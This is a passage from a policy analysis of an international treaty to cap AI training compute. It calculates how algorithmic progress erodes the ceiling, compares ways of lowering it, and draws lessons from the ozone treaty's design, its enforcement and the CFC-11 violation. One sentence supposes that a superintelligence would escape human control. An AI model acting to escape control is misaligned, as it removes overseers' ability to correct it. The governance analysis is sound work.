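| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.6 | 0.07 |

These figures are for chips running at full speed with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume half speed in a faster 8-bit format, which gives the same number of operations per second.

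The 16 H100s that the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored would need about 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only three days for 4 × 10²¹. At the start, anyone who wanted to exceed the ceiling within a month would need around 390 chips, which inspectors might find. As the ceiling falls, the number of chips needed drops below 100 after 15 months, and Scher and colleagues expect detection to become difficult at that size. After just under three years, a cluster small enough that nobody has to declare it could exceed the ceiling within a month.

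The technical body could shrink the permitted cluster, and Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to come down to eight H100-equivalents. This further 50 per cent cut would restore the original two-year barrier for only 7.6 months. At that rate, the permitted cluster would be 7 per cent of one H100 by the fifth year, less powerful than many gaming graphics cards.

The lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, would also have to fall, from 10²² FLOP to about 4 × 10¹⁹ after five years. One H100 could perform that many operations in less than 12 hours, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every half-day job on a single chip, which no inspectorate could do.

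None of this makes a falling ceiling worse than a constant one. If algorithms have improved that much, small clusters can train dangerous models whether or not the law forbids it. Lowering the ceiling makes those runs illegal but does not help anyone find them.

### The margin a yearly review needs

A ceiling that governments review once a year stays fixed between reviews while algorithms improve. Suppose the parties believe 10²⁴ FLOP is the most that is safe with January's algorithms. If they set the ceiling there, a run at the ceiling in December will have almost three times the effective compute they thought safe. To prevent this, they must set January's ceiling at a third of that amount, 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later they must lower it to 1.1 × 10²³, again a third of what is safe by then.

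Delays make the necessary margin larger:

margin = 3^(years between reviews + age of the data + delay before a decision takes effect)

If the reviewers rely on test results that are six months old, and their decision takes another six months to enter into force, a yearly review needs a margin of 3², or nine. A quarterly review with no delays needs a margin of only 1.3. More frequent reviews would therefore benefit developers, because governments would have to forbid fewer runs that are still safe. Both MIRI versions hold a general review conference every three years. If that were the only chance to change the ceiling, the margin would have to be 27, so the faster procedures in both versions are essential.

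All these results depend on the rate of progress. The next table repeats the calculations for the slowest estimate in the previous section, 2.1-fold a year, and for the tenfold guess in Epoch AI's review.

| | 2.1-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to offset a 50% cut | 11.2 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Ceiling after five years, from 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |
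| Time for 16 H100s to reach that ceiling | 18 days | 3 days | 11 minutes |
| Time until 16 H100s can reach the ceiling in 30 days | 4.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Margin for a yearly review without delays | 2.1 | 3 | 10 |

Even at the slow rate, an unmonitored cluster could reach the ceiling in a little over four years. At the fast rate, it could do so in about 17 months, roughly as long as the Copenhagen adjustments took to go from proposal to entry into force. If limits on research slowed gains to threefold every two years, the cluster would need almost six years.

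### Automatic cuts, discretion and formulas

A treaty could lower its compute ceiling on fixed dates, let a council decide each cut, or use a formula based on measured progress. A big advantage of fixed dates is that the ceiling keeps falling during political deadlock, because governments have already agreed to the cuts.

Scheduled cuts fail when the forecast of algorithmic progress is wrong. Suppose a treaty cuts its ceiling to a third every year, but algorithms improve tenfold a year. After five years, the largest legal run has 412 times the effective compute that the drafters intended. If algorithms improve only 2.1-fold a year, the ceiling ends up six times stricter than necessary. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, which makes a dangerously high ceiling more likely, since a schedule fitted to past data would assume that the old rate continues. A company could also time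 its largest run to finish the day before a cut and keep the resulting model, unless the treaty banned older models, as Miotti and Wasil's does.

A council with discretion can respond to such surprises. If a discovery as large as the transformer, worth a 7.2-fold gain, came just after a yearly review, a further threefold gain from other progress would make the largest legal run almost 22 times as effective by the next review. The director-general in the MIRI drafts could act within days if somebody had recognised the discovery. Discretion fails when the council disagrees, which is likely when the evidence is ambiguous. Even without a rival government to persuade, Anthropic needed more than two years to learn how ambiguous its own capability tests could be.

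A formula would take the decision away from the council. One version is:

new ceiling = old ceiling × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed a year ago)

A formula would compare two amounts of compute, each the least with which anyone had reached a chosen test score. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would make much the same comparison, but could then decide how to respond. The formula would follow the actual rate of progress without a vote, which neither of the other methods can do.

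A schedule tied to the measured rate of algorithmic progress would fail if the measurement were unreliable. Studies by Scher and by Gundlach and colleagues showed that the measured rate depends heavily on which test score or older model serves as the reference. The choice of reference would therefore largely determine the schedule, and negotiators would fight over it as hard as they would over the cuts.

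A company could also keep the measured rate low, and the ceiling high, by keeping its most efficient methods secret. A ban on research would make this worse, because law-abiding laboratories would show no progress while a secret project made some. The formula would also reflect a breakthrough only after someone had used it, which may be too late if a single run can cause a catastrophe.

Because the methods fail in different circumstances, a treaty could combine them. It could schedule a cut every few months at a cautious rate, allow the council to change the schedule, and give a director emergency powers for sudden jumps. The council would consider measured progress but would not be bound by it. Each cut would take effect by default, like the 1987 treaty's 50 per cent cut in CFCs.

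Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto a cut to the compute ceiling. If cuts were automatic and both countries had to agree to suspend them, a veto would instead keep the ceiling falling. The drawback is that one government could hold the ceiling down after progress had slowed, and a needlessly strict limit would give the others a reason to leave the treaty. If the schedule assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were 2.1-fold, the ceiling would be about twice as strict as necessary after two years, which would leave time to negotiate. At the same rate of progress, a constant ceiling would by then allow more than four times the intended effective compute.

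## Why states complied with the ozone treaty and whether they would limit compute

A declining limit on AI compute would work only if governments complied with it. Almost every government kept to the ozone schedule, but scholars disagree about how much to credit the treaty's design and how much the circumstances of the 1980s. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), calls those circumstances "unusually favourable" but thinks the design also made a huge difference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), puts more weight on national self-interest. He compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States refused to ratify, and attributes their different outcomes mainly to the costs and benefits American officials expected from each.

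### Substitutes and the chemical industry

Chemical companies at first opposed controls. After Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". The American public took the warning more seriously and cut its demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays. American producers began to look for substitutes, while European producers, under less pressure at home, tried to keep their existing market.

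DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFCs in 1986 and later pledged to stop making them. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear. The company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it probably expected to beat foreign competitors in the market for replacements. DuPont also warned that without wide participation in a treaty, production would move to countries outside it. That fits the commercial explanation, since a company selling new chemicals would lose customers to anyone still free to sell CFCs. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer, followed a few years later. Its interests had led the British government to resist deep cuts in 1987, but by 1990 the company expected to profit from substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

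Substitutes were partly a result of regulation. The aerosol ban gave American companies a reason to look for them, and the prospect of a treaty meant the companies could expect to sell them internationally. Barrett argues that the treaty's targets and dates were always a means of changing technology, and that the treaty gave producers new markets to replace the ones it closed.

### What the United States expected to gain

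In 1987, American officials disagreed about deep cuts, which the EPA supported and the Office of Management and Budget doubted were justified. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls. In estimates that Sunstein reproduces, the EPA also found that the benefits exceeded the costs.

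| Billions of 1985 dollars | With the Montreal Protocol | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The treaty was still worth having because other countries' use of CFCs was growing. The ozone layer was projected to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the agreement.

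The dollar figures are less exact than they look, because they rest on a forecast of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives deaths in the distant future nearly as much weight as deaths today. Sunstein accepts that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but his explanation requires only that officials believed the benefits were large. He knows of no systematic analysis from the time that found otherwise.

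Others doubt that such cost-benefit calculations drive governments. Daniel Magraw, commenting on Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and suggested that governments also act on other considerations. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations whom Sunstein quotes, gives most of the credit for the 50 per cent cut to a group of activist American officials who held an extreme position through months of opposition. Parson's account is compatible with the cost-benefit explanation, because favourable estimates would have made those officials harder to overrule.

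American self-interest explains less about why other countries joined. European governments wanted only a freeze in 1987. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss also mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain and needed other reasons to join.

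### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

The treaty bans trade with non-parties in the controlled substances and in products that contain them, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The original plan was to extend the ban to products made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged this impracticable. Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the parties by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

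The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable way to enforce its limits. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent of it, in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again. Barrett argues that this penalty was unreliable because it depended on the country punishing itself.

The effect of a threat that nobody carried out is hard to measure, since some countries would have joined anyway. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that opened up their trade tended to ratify the ozone amendments faster. This is consistent with Barrett's account, but governments that like trade agreements may also like environmental ones.

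The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990, gave developing countries an incentive to take part. Rich countries pay into the Fund, which covers the costs of compliance, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Fund has since approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023. The sums are modest because the Fund pays for things with a known price, such as new factory equipment.

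Circumstances best explain why the United States, the leading producer, wanted a treaty, while the treaty's design best explains why countries with less at stake joined. Both were needed, because without the other countries, American cuts would have saved almost none of the ozone layer by 2100, and without American enthusiasm, the treaty might have imposed only a freeze.

### The rise in CFC-11 after 2012

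The treaty's most serious known violation began soon after the worldwide ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. Stations far from any factory measure the concentration of CFC-11 in the air. Scientists know roughly how fast the gas breaks down, so they can estimate each year's emissions from its concentration. By 2013 the concentration was falling more slowly than before, when it should have been falling faster. A team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced in 2018 that emissions had risen. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts the first estimate of the increase at 25 per cent over the 2002 to 2012 average.

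Later work corrected for year-to-year changes in winds and mixing. A NOAA fact sheet (2021) gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

| Period | World emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise, 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During the rise, 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Researchers used wind data to trace polluted air that had reached two stations in eastern Asia back to its source. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it, rose and fell in a similar pattern, suggesting new production rather than leaks from old equipment.

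Chinese factories seem to have violated the CFC-11 ban to save money. One factory owner told *The New York Times* that CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. Chinese inspectors found banned substances, though far less than the atmospheric data implied, according to the German science news service idw. China reported that it had arrested people, seized materials and demolished production facilities. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (plus or minus 30 percentage points) of the fall in world CFC-11 emissions by 2019.

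This is a qualified success, because the treaty did not prevent the cheating and about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the announcement. Scientists still cannot identify the source of the rest of the emissions because of gaps in the monitoring network, and NOAA cannot rule out that some production continued. Manufacturers probably put most of the illegal CFC-11 into insulating foam, which may hold an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes and will leak for years. But the ozone layer could tolerate a violation of this size. The episode will probably add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) concludes that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

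More recent evidence is mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful phase-out of that chemical. But EHN's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* describes measurements showing that world emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical plants, were five times higher in 2023 than countries had reported. Eastern China produced 40 per cent of these emissions, although it had installed incinerators with UN help. The treaty requires countries to destroy HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable", so even a clear measurement may not establish a violation.

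### Whether powerful AI has a substitute

Governments care about AI partly as a military technology, and CFCs were never that important to armies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviewed arms control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, for instance on nuclear weapons, but often with a major power to protect them.

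The arms treaties that look like exceptions were easy to accept because states gave up little that they considered militarily useful. The powers that gave up biological weapons in 1972 already had nuclear ones, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent, though the Soviet Union still violated the ban. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in space when few people thought this would be militarily useful, and it did not limit the development of those weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

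The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the MIRI draft cites as a precedent, mostly fits the pattern, even though it limited battleships, which were central to naval power. The signatories kept many of their battleships and could build as many cruisers and submarines as they liked, and Japan later gave notice to end the treaty.

The finding is a warning but not a general rule, because there are few cases and, once a treaty has held, somebody can nearly always name another weapon that made giving up the banned one acceptable. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether verified limits, a non-proliferation regime or an international monopoly is most feasible for AI. The biological case also gives supporters of a ceiling some hope. Germ weapons were less attractive partly because they could harm the side that used them, and supporters of a ceiling believe the same of superintelligence.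 A government that shared this belief would not need a substitute, because it would not regard superintelligence as a usable weapon.

Narrower AI, which Scher and colleagues would still permit, could replace much of what civilian users would lose under a compute ceiling. A hospital that wants better drugs has little reason to care whether a specialised model or a superintelligence discovers them. But nobody knows what more capable general systems would have discovered, so a ceiling may require users to give up far more than a change of refrigerant did.

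Narrower AI can serve as a military substitute only where governments can verify that their rivals use it too. A refrigerator works equally well whatever refrigerant the neighbours use, but the value of a military AI system depends on what the opponent has.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic than VX. The replacements for CFCs were also harmful, and the parties later had to restrict one group of them, HFCs.

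The companies' interests also differ. CFC producers were best placed to make the replacements. AI developers could sell specialised tools, but the leading ones have invested heavily in general systems, and chipmakers would lose sales under a compute ceiling. DuPont backed a freeze only after making progress on substitutes, whereas the equivalent substitute in AI, provably safe general AI, does not exist yet. A ceiling might create a market for it, as the aerosol ban did for new chemicals, but governments would have to impose the ceiling without knowing whether that would happen.

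### What restraint is worth to a government

The EPA could put a figure on harm because researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many lives each additional FLOP puts at risk, so the case for a compute ceiling depends on judgements about a catastrophe that has not happened.

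A simple model shows how much those judgements matter. Suppose that a country gains an advantage worth A if it builds a powerful system successfully, but that the project has a chance p of ending in a catastrophe that costs the country L. If its rivals' plans are left aside, the country should hold back when:

p × L > (1 − p) × A

A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe should hold back if the loss would be more than nine times the gain from success. At 1 per cent, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. A government that takes the possibility of human extinction seriously will find either condition easy to meet, while one that sees AI as a stronger version of existing weapons may doubt that either is met.

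A country that holds back alone avoids the risk from its own project but not from its rivals' projects, and it also falls behind. The United States could expect more than a third of the treaty's benefits from cutting CFCs on its own, but a country that stopped training large models on its own might gain very little safety. Governments that mainly fear falling behind are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma that the ozone negotiators did not face. This dilemma does not arise for governments that expect any superintelligence to escape control, because they would not benefit from building one first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

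Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that timing affects whether states accept limits, because a government unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to accept them than one confident of winning. They also warn that a cap could backfire by keeping several rivals close to a breakthrough. Without a cap, one might pull so far ahead that the others give up.

Payments modeled on the Multilateral Fund could help persuade countries that have little compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which countries outside the AI "club" would get access to the club's products but not the underlying technology. But the United States and China would be the hardest to persuade, because neither lacks money and no payment would make up for a rival's secret military advantage.

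### Chip controls as leverage

A treaty limiting compute could carry a stronger sanction than the ozone treaty did. Many companies could make CFCs, but only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chip companies also depend on American design software, which lets the United States restrict sales by firms in other countries.

The US government already uses this power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The rule covers this remote use, which the ozone treaty never had to consider because CFCs cannot be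 used remotely.

US controls on chip exports to China are unilateral, unlike the ozone treaty's trade ban, which a country could escape by joining the treaty and accepting its limits. China cannot regain access to chips by limiting its own training, because the United States has not made that offer and has no compute ceiling of its own. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to join a treaty.

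American export controls on chips could give countries a reason to limit compute if the United States offered to relax them for any country that accepted inspections and a ceiling. The members-only chip sales proposed by Scher and colleagues would work this way. But a country that already has to manage without American chips has less to lose from being refused them and a strong reason to develop its own, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt how long the controls will remain effective. The leverage may be greatest before China can replace the imports.

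Enforcing the treaty would also require leverage over the United States. The Netherlands and other suppliers could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to an American government that broke the treaty, but they would risk their trade and their alliance with a far stronger country. Barrett observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Pressure from chip companies could also weaken the sanctions. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict export control committee with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

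Even without that leverage, chip controls could help inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats them as a form of non-proliferation that gives treaty members more confidence in each other's compliance, since keeping chips from anyone likely to misuse them leaves fewer places to hide a forbidden project. It suggests similar protection for algorithms, training data and AI systems that could automate restricted research.

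### An independent check on compute

Scientists didn't need China's permission to discover the extra CFC-11, because the gas mixed into the atmosphere and they could measure it from islands and mountaintops. Even this kind of monitoring requires steady funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

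Scientists could measure the CFC-11 violation in the air from a distance, and then had to look for the factories. A training run leaves no such trace. Satellites can find large data centres, and electricity use gives some idea of their size, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Inspectors could therefore find most of the large facilities but would still have to work out whether anything inside them broke the rules.

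Checking whether states comply with a compute limit requires access to their facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, concludes that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. It attributes violations of the Biological Weapons Convention to the treaty's lack of formal verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectorates, as the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. But nuclear inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not submitted to anything so intrusive. Cryptographic tools might one day let a data centre prove that it followed the rules without revealing its work, although the governments involved would need to trust the tools.

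The nearest equivalent to an atmospheric measurement would be a chip ledger. Since few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could compare the number produced with the number in declared data centres, and any gap would suggest hidden computing. Like the CFC-11 measurements, this comparison could reveal cheating even if a government lied about its own facilities, but it would depend on honest production records and would miss a secret chip factory.

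Verification of a compute limit would also have to be much more accurate than it has been for the ozone treaty. World emissions of CFC-11 were almost a quarter above their earlier level for several years, yet the ozone layer is still expected to recover. If manufacturers had made a million H100-equivalents and inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours at full speed.
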